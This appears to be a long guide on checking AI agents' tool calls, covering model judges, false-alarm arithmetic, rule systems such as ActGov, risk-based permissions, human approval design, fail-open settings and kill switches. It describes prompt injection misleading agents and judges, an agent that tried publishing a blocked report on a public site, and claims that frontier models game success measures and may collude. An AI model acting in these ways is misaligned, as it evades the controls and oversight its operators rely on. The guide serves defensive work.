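When no fixed rule settles whether to allow an agent's action, a company can use a model judge, which is a classifier or language model that estimates whether the action is harmful or against policy. The company can also compare the action with what the agent usually does.

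### How each check reaches a verdict

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples. To build one for legal advice, the retailer would collect a few thousand replies, have people mark the ones that give legal advice, and train the classifier to reproduce their marks. The classifier then gives each new reply a score between 0 and 1, and a program blocks the reply if the score is above a threshold, say 0.8. A lower threshold catches more legal advice but also blocks more harmless replies. If the examples were all about returns, the scores for replies about injuries would be unreliable.

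A general-purpose language model can act as judge without this training. The checking service sends it the policy in plain English, the user's request and the proposed action, with instructions to return one of a few fixed answers, such as "allow", "block" or "unsure". For the lamp, the service would send the customer's message and the proposed $90 refund, and the judge would decide whether the amount matches her complaint. The retailer can change the policy by editing the text. But a small change in wording can change the verdict, and the same input may get different answers. Hostile text in the customer's message can also mislead the judge as well as the agent, because both receive it.

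Security teams already use comparisons with usual behaviour to catch employees who misuse valid logins. In Computer Weekly's *Exabeam*, Steve Wilson, chief AI and product officer of the security company Exabeam, argues that companies should treat agents as insider threats too. Suppose the support agent issues 40 refunds on an average day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number usually varies) of 6. A day with 70 refunds is five standard deviations above the average:

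```
(70 − 40) / 6 = 5
```

Someone should investigate such a day, although the cause may be a faulty batch of lamps. The comparison measures how unusual an action is, not whether it breaks a policy. The mistaken $90 refund looks like any other refund. An agent that has emailed customer records to an agency every Friday since its maker built it also looks normal. A new agent has no history to compare with.

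### What the checks cost

| Check | Time added to each call | Cost of each call | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Usually a small fraction of a second | Very low | Labelling examples, and retraining when the policy changes |
| Language model as judge | From a few tenths of a second to several seconds | A charge for all the text it processes | Testing again when the instructions or the model change |
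| Comparison with usual behaviour | Very little, if the service keeps running totals | Very low | Collecting weeks of logs, and updating them when the agent's job changes |

A classifier fits easily within Copilot Studio's one-second limit, but a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering may not.

The charges depend on how much of the conversation the service sends, because language models are usually priced by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, judging a million calls a day at 2,000 tokens each would cost $2,000 a day. Running the model often costs less than dealing with its mistakes.

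### Nine violations and a thousand false alarms

Suppose a large company's agents make one million tool calls a day, and ten of them are bad. A model judge catches 90% of bad calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. It catches nine of the ten, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 good calls. Fewer than one in a hundred of its blocks are right:

```
share of blocks that are right = c × b / (c × b + f × (n − b))
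                               = 9 / (9 + 1,000)
                               ≈ 0.9%
```

Here n is the number of calls, b the number of bad ones, c the share of bad calls that the judge catches, and f the share of good calls that it wrongly flags.

A vendor could truthfully describe this judge as 99.9% accurate, yet most of its blocks are wrong because good calls outnumber bad ones by about 100,000 to one. Catching all ten bad calls would raise the share of correct blocks to only 1.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 8.3%. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate before the catch rate.

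If a person spends three minutes reviewing each block, the 1,009 blocks take about 50 hours of work a day. Reviewers will soon expect every block to be a mistake, and may dismiss the nine that are correct.

The judge may still be worth having. It raises about 111 false alarms for each bad call it catches, so it saves money if a bad call costs more than about 111 times as much as a false alarm. If a leaked customer list costs $50,000 and a wrongly blocked email costs $5, the company should accept the false alarms. If false alarms also cost $5 when the judge checks refunds, the company shouldn't use it to catch $90 refunds that should have been $10, because each one loses only $80.

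### Judging fewer calls

The company can improve these figures without improving the judge. Suppose 20,000 of the million calls use high-risk tools, which can pay money, delete records or send something outside the company, and eight of the ten bad calls are among them. Suppose also that 18,000 of these calls are order confirmations with fixed wording that go to the address on file. A fixed rule can allow these, which leaves 2,000 for the judge.

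| Calls that the judge checks | Number of calls | Bad calls among them | Caught on average | False alarms | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| High-risk tools only | 20,000 | 8 | 7.2 | 20 | 26% |
| High-risk tools, without standard confirmations | 2,000 | 8 | 7.2 | 2 | 78% |

Limiting the judge to high-risk tools cuts the review work from 50 hours to under an hour and a half, and the hypothetical bill from $2,000 to $40, but the company catches about two fewer bad calls a day. The missed calls use lower-risk tools, such as a search that opens a confidential file. If the agent then tries to email the file, the judge reviews that call and may catch it.

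The last row is probably too optimistic because it assumes the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1%. The remaining calls include unusual refunds and free-text emails, which are harder to judge than standard confirmations. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the remaining calls, there are 20 false alarms again and the share of correct blocks falls back to 26%.

A company could also have a second judge check only the calls that the first one blocks. If both had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently, about eight bad calls and one false alarm out of the 1,009 blocked calls would stay blocked. But two judges built on similar models tend to make mistakes on the same calls. If the second judge upheld half of the false alarms, only 1.6% of the remaining blocks would be correct.

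### What researchers have measured

The invented false-alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic. The model judge that Sistla and colleagues tested on coding agents wrongly blocked 3.5% of harmless runs. At that rate, the company's 20,000 high-risk calls would produce about 700 false alarms. However, Sistla and colleagues were comparing the judge with their own system, so the test wasn't independent, and a coding agent's run is not closely comparable to a single refund or email.

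In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested DRIFT, another team's defence, which checks whether an agent is departing from its intended course. DRIFT's results on the AgentDojo benchmark varied with the agent's model. With Qwen3.6-flash, DRIFT cut successful attacks from 6.9% to 0.4%, but the agent completed only 34.7% of ordinary tasks, down from 85.7%. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, the agent completed 79.6% of its tasks, but attacks succeeded slightly more often with DRIFT (6.3%) than without (6.1%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that such defences depend on how well the underlying model can plan and check actions. They too were promoting a rival system, and a fall in completed tasks is only an indirect measure of false alarms.

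A vendor's count of detected attacks can't replace these measurements. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* summarises Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which covers 90 days of data from AI systems on the Azure cloud. Malicious links in the output of models and tools made up 52% of the observed attack activity, and abuse of tools and agents made up 12%. The data excludes undetected attacks, so it can't show what share Microsoft caught.

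Detectors generally catch fewer attacks once attackers adapt to them, so a catch rate measured on a fixed set of known attacks is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast. A buyer should ask who measured the vendor's two rates, on what kind of agent, and whether the attackers in the test could adapt.

### Letting a model find the fact and a rule decide

In Zhang and colleagues' own system, ActGov, the language model only extracts facts that ordinary code can't, and a fixed rule makes the decision. For an email, one such fact is where the recipient's address came from. The employee may have typed it, the agent may have found it in a customer's record, or an attacker may have planted it in a document.

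ActGov describes each proposed call through a set of facts, which it obtains in three ways:

- Code takes some facts directly from the call and the agent's history, such as whether the tool sends anything outside.
- The language model supplies facts that require reading, but it must choose each answer from a fixed list. The possible origins of an input include the user's own request, untrusted content, the model's own invention and "unknown".
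- Code combines these into further facts, such as whether an address that a tool returned is valid for the current task.

One group of rules limits the agent to the tools and resources that the user's request needs. Another applies to every task, and blocks, for example, an action whose target came from untrusted content. The remaining rules cover uncertain cases and can require a person's approval. The retailer could write a version for its support agent's emails:

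```
A language model picks the origin of the recipient's address:
    employee, customer_record, outside_text or unknown

Code then decides:
    If the origin is outside_text, deny.
    If the origin is unknown, ask a person.
    Otherwise, apply the records rule.
```

Hostile text could still make the model pick the wrong origin, but it can't make the model grant an exception, because the model only returns one of four values and doesn't control what happens next.

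Before anyone uses the rules, a language model drafts them from the tools' descriptions, examples of ordinary tasks and records of earlier attacks. A solver, like the one in Progent, then looks for a case in which the rules break a safety requirement:

```
∃ r, v : Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and ¬ means "not". The solver searches for a possible combination of facts, r, and a decision, v, that fit the rules P but violate the requirement A. If it finds one, the rules need correcting. Otherwise, they meet the requirement for every combination of facts. An administrator then reviews the rules.

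This proof doesn't show that the model read its input correctly. If the model labels an attacker's address as part of the customer's record, the rule will allow the email, and the solver can't detect the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often need to take legitimate instructions or addresses from outside content. They developed the rules on half of each benchmark's attack cases and tested them on the other half. Each cell gives the result without ActGov, then with it.

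| Model running the agent | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDyn: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6%; 0.4% | 66.7%; 66.7% | 6.9%; 0% | 85.7%; 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6%; 0.7% | 76.7%; 60.0% | 6.1%; 0% | 87.8%; 75.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6%; 0.4% | 65.0%; 61.7% | 3.1%; 0% | 85.7%; 73.5% |
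| GPT-4o mini | 11.1%; 0.7% | 46.7%; 43.3% | 3.6%; 0% | 65.3%; 61.2% |

The agents resisted most attacks even without ActGov. On AgentDyn, 24 of 280 attacks on DeepSeek-v4-pro succeeded without ActGov, and two (0.7%) succeeded with it. But the agents completed fewer tasks with ActGov in seven of the eight comparisons. Their completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by up to 17 percentage points, and DeepSeek-v4-pro's completion rate on AgentDyn during attacks fell from 72.9% to 51.1%.

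In the comparison with Progent, the model's reading helped on the benchmark with less predictable tasks. On AgentDojo, where tasks are more predictable, the DeepSeek-v4-pro agent completed 81.6% of ordinary tasks with Progent's rules about tool names and inputs, and 75.5% with ActGov. On AgentDyn, it completed 21.7% with Progent and 60.0% with ActGov. The favourable results that Progent's developers reported may therefore not hold for agents that have to take addresses and other details from what they read. However, Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and ActGov had an advantage because its rules were developed on the same benchmarks.

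ActGov's rules worked badly outside the setting for which Zhang and colleagues developed them. With rules from AgentDojo, the agent completed 10.0% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn. With rules from AgentDyn, it completed 22.4% on AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded in either case, mostly because the rules blocked so much. Human review also seems to matter. In fully automatic runs with fewer rounds of correction, the best rules let the agent complete 53.3% of the AgentDyn tasks, and rules drafted by two other models let it complete about 30%.

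A company that adopts this method should expect to write rules for each kind of agent based on that agent's tasks. It should also measure how often the model picks the right origin and how long this takes, because Zhang and colleagues reported only completed tasks and successful attacks. On Copilot Studio, the model would have to finish its reading within the one-second limit.

### Narrowing an agent's access as its risk rises

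A verdict can lead to reduced access instead of a block. In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, Abdo (2026) presents Microsoft's announcement of 19 October 2026, which describes access that shrinks as an agent's behaviour becomes more suspicious. Nadim Abdo is Microsoft's vice-president for identity and network access, and the description that follows is the vendor's account of its own products.

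According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026), a feature called Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the access an approved task needs, and only until the task ends. The agent can't get access that its user lacks. While the agent works, Dynamic Agent Risk estimates its risk from its configuration, the resources it can reach, the harm it could do and signs that it is drifting from what the user or company intended.

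As the estimate rises, Dynamic Conditional Access can let the agent read data but not change it, limit its network connections, or require a person's approval. At the highest levels, it can isolate or stop the agent. In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expense claims comes across suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated, so it loses permission to approve expenses but can still review them.

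For the retailer, this could mean that the support agent loses its refund tool after a suspicious email but can still look up orders. A false alarm would then do less damage than stopping the agent altogether. But removing the tool may affect every later customer until somebody restores it, whereas blocking a single call affects one customer. The retailer still needs the refund rule, because an agent with a low risk score could otherwise pay $180 without approval. The agent may also take its first harmful action before its score changes.

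Microsoft also announced Guardian Agents, which investigate why an agent's risk has changed and recommend or apply restrictions. The Indian Express reports that they are meant to supervise every action of every agent around the clock. It quotes Hayete Gallot, Microsoft's head of security, who wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted" because their training rewards results and often leads them to game the measure of success. She added that agents may collude with one another.

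This raises the question of whether an AI agent can be trusted to supervise another. Part of Microsoft's answer, as Abdo puts it in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*, is that "we should not ask a model to be its own security authority". Fixed controls outside the model are supposed to set the limits, and people keep control of consequential decisions. With a separate supervisor, an agent no longer checks its own actions, but the supervisor could still misread the same hostile text, particularly if it runs on a similar model. Wilson has warned that using AI to police AI agents may be impractical, though his company sells behaviour analysis.

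None of this coverage reports how many harmful actions the new features catch or how many harmless ones they restrict. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*, Microsoft made four agents generally available in November for triaging alerts, investigating attacks and related work. It is unclear whether the release included the Guardian Agents. A buyer should ask about this, and how much continuous supervision would cost. Microsoft plans to offer a cost estimator.

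### When to use a model judge

The best argument for model judges is that some violations have no other automatic check. The refund rule allows the mistaken $90 refund, and a search for customer numbers finds nothing in an email about three hotels in Leeds. A judge with access to the customer's message or the supplier's email might flag both. It might also catch an action that nobody thought to write a rule about. People can't review a million calls a day, and according to Mondaq, Microsoft's report calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", because the system that decides when to consult a person is often the one under attack.

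There are equally practical reasons not to rely on these judges. A company usually doesn't know its judge's error rates on its own agents, and a vendor can change them by updating the model. An auditor who reruns a decision may get a different answer. An attacker can put text meant for the judge in the same email that reaches the agent. Companies may also be tempted to leave an agent with broad permissions because a judge checks its actions, which makes each missed violation more harmful.

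The retailer can get much of the benefit with less of the risk by treating the judge as one more layer of rules and applying the strictest answer from any layer. A judge fooled by an attacker can then fail to stop a call, but it can't approve a $180 refund or release an email that the records rule forbids. For most calls, the judge should be able to change "allow" to "ask" but not to "deny", so that a false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time but doesn't block the customer's request. On Copilot Studio, this again requires the separate approval service.

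No fixed rule settles what counts as legal advice, and it appears in the agent's replies, which the tool-call check doesn't cover. The retailer can have a classifier look for customers' messages about injuries or lawsuits and pass those conversations to an employee. If the classifier flags a conversation by mistake, the customer talks to a person unnecessarily. A second check can then look for legal advice in the agent's replies in the remaining conversations, where it should be much rarer.

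## Deciding what happens when a check blocks, errs or times out

Suppose a check blocks the confirmation email after the support agent has refunded a customer $80 and updated her record. The block may have prevented a leak, but the customer doesn't know about the refund and may complain again. The retailer has to decide in advance what happens when a check blocks an action, crashes or times out.

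| Response | When it fits | What the user and maker see | What may be left half done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one call | The agent can correct the fault, such as a missing amount | The user may notice nothing; the maker finds the refusal in the log | Earlier steps stand, and later ones may still run |
| End the session | The agent shows signs of prompt injection or keeps proposing forbidden calls | The user learns that the request failed; the maker gets an alert | Every step after the block |
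| Remove sensitive content | The rest of the message is useful without it | The recipient gets an edited message; the maker finds the change in the log | Usually nothing, though the message may no longer make sense |
| Hold for approval | The rule allows the action if a person agrees | The user learns that the request is waiting; the maker sees it as pending | The held step and any that depend on it |
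| Narrow the agent's permissions | The agent looks suspicious but can still do some work safely | Some requests fail for all users until someone restores access | Tasks that need the missing tool |
| Suspend the agent | Harm is continuing, or nobody knows the cause | Nobody can use the agent | Every task in progress |

Refusing one call works best if the agent can carry on. In Jin and colleagues' design, the model gets a message about the refused call and can propose something else. When Copilot Studio refuses a call, it probably ends the agent's turn.

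An agent that carries on after a refusal may look for a way around it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that such workarounds are often useful but can feel like overreach if the person objected to the action's purpose rather than the particular permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal example. A coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and a classifier blocked the attempt. The retailer should therefore apply the records rule to every tool that can send data out. It can also limit the number of attempts. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking its user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

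### Repairing half-finished work

The sequence of the agent's steps determines how much damage a block causes. If the agent marks an order as refunded before it proposes the refund, and a manager then rejects the refund, the record is false. The next employee who opens it may turn the customer away. The retailer can prevent this by having the payment system mark the order only after it pays the refund.

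Other cases need a person to finish or reverse the work. According to Microsoft, the request Copilot Studio sends to a checking service can include IDs for the plan and current step, plus the results of recent tool calls. The service can use these to record which steps finished before the block. For the $80 refund, an employee would see that the money had gone out and send the customer a standard confirmation. If the agent makes the repair itself, its calls should go through the same checks.

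### Setting up an approval

*Set up tool confirmation*, from the low-code platform Creatio, describes two ways to route an agent's request to run a tool. With self-confirmation, the person chatting with the agent has five minutes by default to answer before the request goes to a designated approver. With delegated approval, it goes straight to the approver. If the approver doesn't answer within 60 minutes, the agent receives a refusal and continues without running the tool.

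The refund rule needs delegated approval, because the person chatting with the support agent is the customer. The retailer also has to change the policy's mode, because by default a new Creatio policy logs the calls it covers without holding them.

Copilot Studio may soon make approvals easier to set up. Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), a roadmap entry dated 1 September, listed a per-tool approval switch as in development and planned for release that month. A person can approve a call once, approve the tool for the whole session, or deny the call. The request appears in the channel where the agent is deployed, so the retailer should check that it reaches a manager rather than the person asking for the money. The entry doesn't mention an amount limit, so the retailer would probably still need its two refund tools. Approving the tool for the whole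 session could also let a second large refund through.

n8n has a simpler version. According to n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, the workflow pauses, and the tool then either runs with the inputs that the model chose or doesn't run at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a third option, letting the approver change the inputs, as well as a sign of whether the action can be undone. A manager could then reduce a $180 refund to $30. The rule should check the new call too.

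For the broken lamp, the request might look like this:

```
Order 48213: one lamp, $180 paid on 2 October
Proposed refund: $180
Already refunded on this order: $0
Customer's message: "The lamp arrived broken."
If you approve: she gets the full price back and keeps the lamp.
Refunds can't be reversed.
[Approve]  [Reject]  [Change amount]
Answer by 17:00. Without an answer, no refund goes out.
```

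The approval service should fill in the refund summary from the payment system and the original message. If the agent wrote the summary, hostile text could make a bad refund look harmless. The request should also name the agent. Microsoft's *Human in the loop* explains that approval messages from its workflow connector always show the creator of the workflow, to stop people from faking the sender. A manager may therefore see the name of a colleague who built the workflow a year ago and had nothing to do with the refund.

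The request and the approval need separate time limits. The request might stay open until the end of the working day, while the approval might last an hour, as in the AgentCore rule. The payment system should check the order again before it pays, because another employee may have refunded it while the request was waiting.

An unanswered request should never count as approved. Microsoft lets a maker send one request for information to several people, which helps if the first is away. In a tutorial by Adam the Automator, a refund workflow escalates the request when nobody answers in time. Creatio's time limit is 60 minutes by default. At that setting, a complaint that arrives at 11 p.m. is refused at midnight if nobody answers, so the retailer needs a longer limit or a night shift.

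The customer also needs to hear the result. Collab365's *Microsoft limits async agent flow callbacks by channel* reports that workflows called by Copilot Studio agents can now run longer than the old two-minute limit, but late replies don't work in Microsoft 365 Copilot or by phone. The retailer can tell the customer that a person will decide, then email her once the manager answers.

### What approvers miss

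*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests what an approver needs to see. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the approver knows where the file's contents came from.

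Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The inputs, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
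| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed more information. The difference between the last two screens is less certain, because the estimated range includes the possibility of no effect. The consequence statement also didn't help when the violation depended on several linked steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

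A manager at work may do worse, since most requests they see are harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But in a coding study with 1,053 hired testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

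Anthropic was promoting that classifier, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. A refund is also easier to understand than a computer command. Still, managers who approve refunds all day may show the same decline over long sessions.

Some people no longer review what an agent does because its actions are approved automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of those, and uninformative prompts in 31.

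### Sending fewer requests

Gourab Basu told Help Net Security that without a policy on which actions need a person, manual review becomes a bottleneck or people bypass it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a check that reduces the load by first denying forbidden actions, then allowing low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a person. The check sorts actions by how easily someone could undo them and how much damage they could do.

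Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated why this could improve safety. The model assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then gets worse:

```
r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))
```

Here r is the chance of catching a dangerous action, and n is the number of requests so far. With C at 25, a reviewer who has handled 45 requests catches 60%. When the simulated system sent this reviewer all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of the actions, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions skipped review. Both figures are high because Turan chose hard cases.

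An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In the simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action among 50 routine ones. If the system sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the system sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 routine actions.

Turan points out that these results come from the assumed fatigue curve, not from real reviewers, but they do show what the retailer should measure. If 60 refunds a day exceed $100 and each takes two minutes to review, managers need two hours a day. If a $50 limit raised the number to 240, they would need eight hours, and the extra requests could make them miss a bad $900 refund.

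Batching can also reduce interruptions, for example by asking people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, according to Anthropic. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may reject many because they want a different result, not because the plan is dangerous. Plan approval doesn't suit the refund rule, because a refund plan may not yet include an amount. The retailer could instead show a manager ten complete refund requests at noon and four o'clock, with a separate decision for each, since a single "approve all" button would bring back the original problem.

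*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options reduce prompts by widening what the agent may do without the user noticing. Restricting where the agent can act is a safer way to reduce prompts if someone configures the restriction correctly. Anthropic's containment for Claude Code cut prompts by 84%. The retailer's fixed stock enquiry also reduces prompts, because an email with no free text doesn't need a manager's approval.

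*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, adding deliberate friction and flagging poor-quality approvals. The retailer could investigate approvals made in under three seconds, or require a manager to type the amount of any refund above $500.

### When the check gives no answer

When a check can't return a result, it fails open if it lets the call through and fails closed if it stops the call. Suppose a company's agents make 200,000 tool calls a day, and the check returns no result in time for 0.5% of them. Failing open would let those 1,000 calls through unchecked each day, and failing closed would stop them.

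The interruptions affect a larger share of tasks than of calls. If each task has ten calls and time-outs are independent, the chance that a task is interrupted is:

```
1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%
```

Of 20,000 tasks a day, about 980 would stop partway through, and some would leave half-finished work.

Failing open can look safer than it is, because time-outs tend to happen together. If ten calls in a million are bad and 1,000 calls a day go unchecked, a bad one gets through about once every 100 days. But if the checking service is down for an hour, more than 8,000 calls go through unchecked. An attacker may also be able to cause a time-out, for example by sending a very long message that slows the check.

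The company can avoid much of this choice by setting, for each tool, what happens when a check errs or times out. Suppose 4,000 of the daily calls use high-risk tools. If only those calls fail closed, about 20 calls a day stop instead of 1,000. A ten-call task with one high-risk call would then be interrupted 0.5% of the time.

| Tool | If the check doesn't answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the product catalogue | Allow | The information is public |
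| Read a customer record | Block, or mark the history as incomplete | Later email checks need to know about it |
| Issue a refund | Block, unless the payment system enforces the limit | The shop may not get the money back |
| Send free-text email outside the company | Block | Nobody can recall the data |

The records rule links reading a record to sending an email, even though reading seems less risky. If the lookup goes ahead while the checking service is down, the service may have no log of it when the agent proposes an email ten seconds later. Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns "unknown" for such gaps, rather than "allowed" or "violation", and its strict setting blocks both unknown actions and violations.

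Copilot Studio has one setting for errors and time-outs in each environment, and it applies to every tool there. The retailer can put its high-risk agents in an environment that blocks tool calls when a check errs or times out, and its handbook agent in one that allows them. However, the support agent's catalogue searches and refunds would still share the same setting.

The checking service can avoid this by setting its own, shorter time limit. Suppose it has to answer within one second. If the payment system hasn't replied after 0.7 seconds, the service stops waiting and bases its answer on the tool, allowing a catalogue search but blocking a refund. The platform's setting then matters only if the service itself is unreachable or too slow. For the support agent, that setting should be "block".

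If a platform can only fail open, the retailer should also enforce the rule in the payment system or mail server, or remove the agent's access to the high-risk tool. If it can only fail closed, running a second copy of the checking service reduces interruptions. One retry would cut the 1,000 unanswered calls to five if failures were independent, but during an outage the retry would usually fail too.

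### The delay in a ten-step task

Each check adds a delay before its call can run. These times are invented:

| What the company checks | Added time in a ten-call task |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule on every call, at 0.05 seconds each | 0.5 seconds |
| A fixed rule that queries another system on every call, at 0.2 seconds each | 2 seconds |
| A model judge on every call, at 1.5 seconds each | 15 seconds |
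| The first rule on every call, then the judge on two high-risk calls | 3.5 seconds |

An employee in a chat window would notice a 15-second delay, but a customer waiting for an email probably wouldn't. The judge in this example would also exceed Copilot Studio's time limit on every call.

The average response time doesn't show how often a check is slow. If 1% of checks take more than a second, about 9.6% of tasks with ten calls will include at least one wait that long. The company should therefore base its time limit on the slowest checks, not the average. It can also run a fixed rule and a judge at the same time, so that the call waits only for the slower one.

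Human approval takes much longer. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed about half a minute to decide with the more detailed screens, even though they already had the request in front of them. While it waits, an agent should finish any harmless work that doesn't depend on the answer.

### Stopping an agent, a connector or a whole platform

In an emergency, the retailer should use the narrowest stop that it knows will work.

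| What to stop | How | Who can do it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Copilot Studio agent | Quarantine it | A global, AI or Power Platform administrator | Nothing, unless other agents depend on it |
| One agent's refunds or email, on any platform | Disable its account in the payment or mail system | The owner of that system | Nothing, if the agent has its own account |
| One connector | Block it in the platform's data policy | The platform's administrator | Every agent that uses it in those environments |
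| A whole platform | Turn off its model, or withdraw all its access to company systems | Platform and identity administrators together | Every agent on it |

According to Microsoft, quarantining a Copilot Studio agent stops users and makers from interacting with it but doesn't delete it or hide it from them. To quarantine an agent, an administrator needs its ID, the environment's ID and an application with the right permission, so the retailer should record the IDs in its registry and prepare the command before an emergency. Quarantine doesn't work on the oldest kind of chatbot, but the system still reports success, so the administrator should always send the agent a test message afterwards.

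Blocking a connector is useful when several agents misbehave in the same way or nobody knows which agent is responsible. Agents may still be able to reach the connected system through general web requests. If so, the system's owner should disable the agents' accounts there.

Boswell writes on ServiceNow's website that administrators can deactivate individual skills and agents, or remove a model provider, which can effectively turn off generative AI on the platform. Techzine reports that ServiceNow's AI Control Tower can shut down an agent that acts outside its authorised scope.

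ServiceNow also has an automatic switch for runaway agents, but it reacts slowly by default. *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes the default threshold: an agent must run five times on each of at least 25 records within 24 hours, for three days in a row. The switch therefore responds only after at least 375 runs, and its default response is only a warning. This can catch an agent stuck in a loop, but it wouldn't stop one that leaks the customer list in a single email.

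Stopping new runs may not stop those already in progress. The person responding should also cancel running tasks, turn off scheduled and email triggers, and look for approved refunds that haven't gone out yet. Otherwise, a manager who answers a pending request could restart the payment after the agent has stopped.

The retailer should let more people stop an agent than restart it. A night-shift security analyst could have a tool that can quarantine any agent but change nothing else, while stopping a connector or a platform would need an on-call administrator. Before an agent restarts, its owner and the security team should both agree, and someone should work through the refunds, records and emails it left unfinished.

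## Testing the rules, introducing them and keeping the evidence

If the retailer switches on the refund rule for every agent at once, and one platform sends the amount as text instead of a number, the rule will deny every refund from that platform. It is harder to notice that nobody has connected an environment to the checking service, because its agents work normally without any check. The retailer can find both mistakes by introducing the rule in stages, then regularly testing it with actions that it must refuse.

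### Introducing a rule in five stages

The thresholds in this table are starting points, and a company should adjust them to what its mistakes cost.

| Stage | What the retailer does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the rule on past tool calls | Every sample call gets the right answer, and someone has explained every past call that the rule would have denied |
| Report-only mode | Evaluates live calls and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing | The rule has run for two weeks, including a month end, and has evaluated at least 99% of agents' refunds |
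| Review | Goes through the recorded blocks with the makers of the agents | The rule would wrongly stop fewer than one legitimate call in 1,000, and every affected maker has a fix or an exception |
| Blocking for high-risk agents | Enforces the rule on the highest risk level | For two weeks, every live test passes and managers answer approval requests on time |
| Widening | Enforces the rule on the medium level, then the low level | Each level meets the same conditions before the next one starts |

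The retailer takes the refunds for the replay from the payment system's log. It has to run them in their original sequence and rebuild the unapproved total on each order as it stood at the time. If it uses today's totals, it counts some refunds twice.

Suppose agents issued 9,000 refunds last month, and the rule returns "allow" for 7,110, "ask" for 1,800 and "deny" for 90. The 1,800 "ask" results come to 60 a day, so before any refunds are delayed, finance can check whether it has enough managers to review them. In 70 of the 90 denials, the platform sent the amount as text, so the adapter needs fixing. The other 20 refunds were in pounds, and finance has to set a limit for them.

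A replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. Past calls may also include few violations, so the retailer should add invented ones, such as two $90 refunds on one order. The records rule is harder to replay because old logs may leave out what the agent read before it sent an email.

If a product lacks a report-only mode, a company that runs its own checking service can create one. For Copilot Studio, the service returns "allow" for every call and logs the decision it would otherwise have returned. Agents can still pay $180 without approval during this stage, so the retailer should keep any existing approval step switched on. It can also set a temporary limit in the payment system above any ordinary refund, say $1,000.

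Makers help with the review because they know what their agents are for. But a maker also has a reason to call every block a mistake, so finance should make the final decision on the refund rule. Holding a $180 refund for approval isn't a wrongful block, even if the customer deserves the money.

Finding no mistakes in a small sample proves little. If the true rate of wrongful blocks is p, the chance of seeing none in n legitimate calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on the rate:

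```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3 / n
```

To be reasonably sure that the rule wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate calls, the retailer needs about 3,000 legitimate calls without a wrongful block. At 300 refunds a day, that takes ten days or slightly longer. The calculation assumes that the calls are independent. Testing the rule on 3,000 nearly identical refunds for broken lamps would show little about how it treats an unusual refund.

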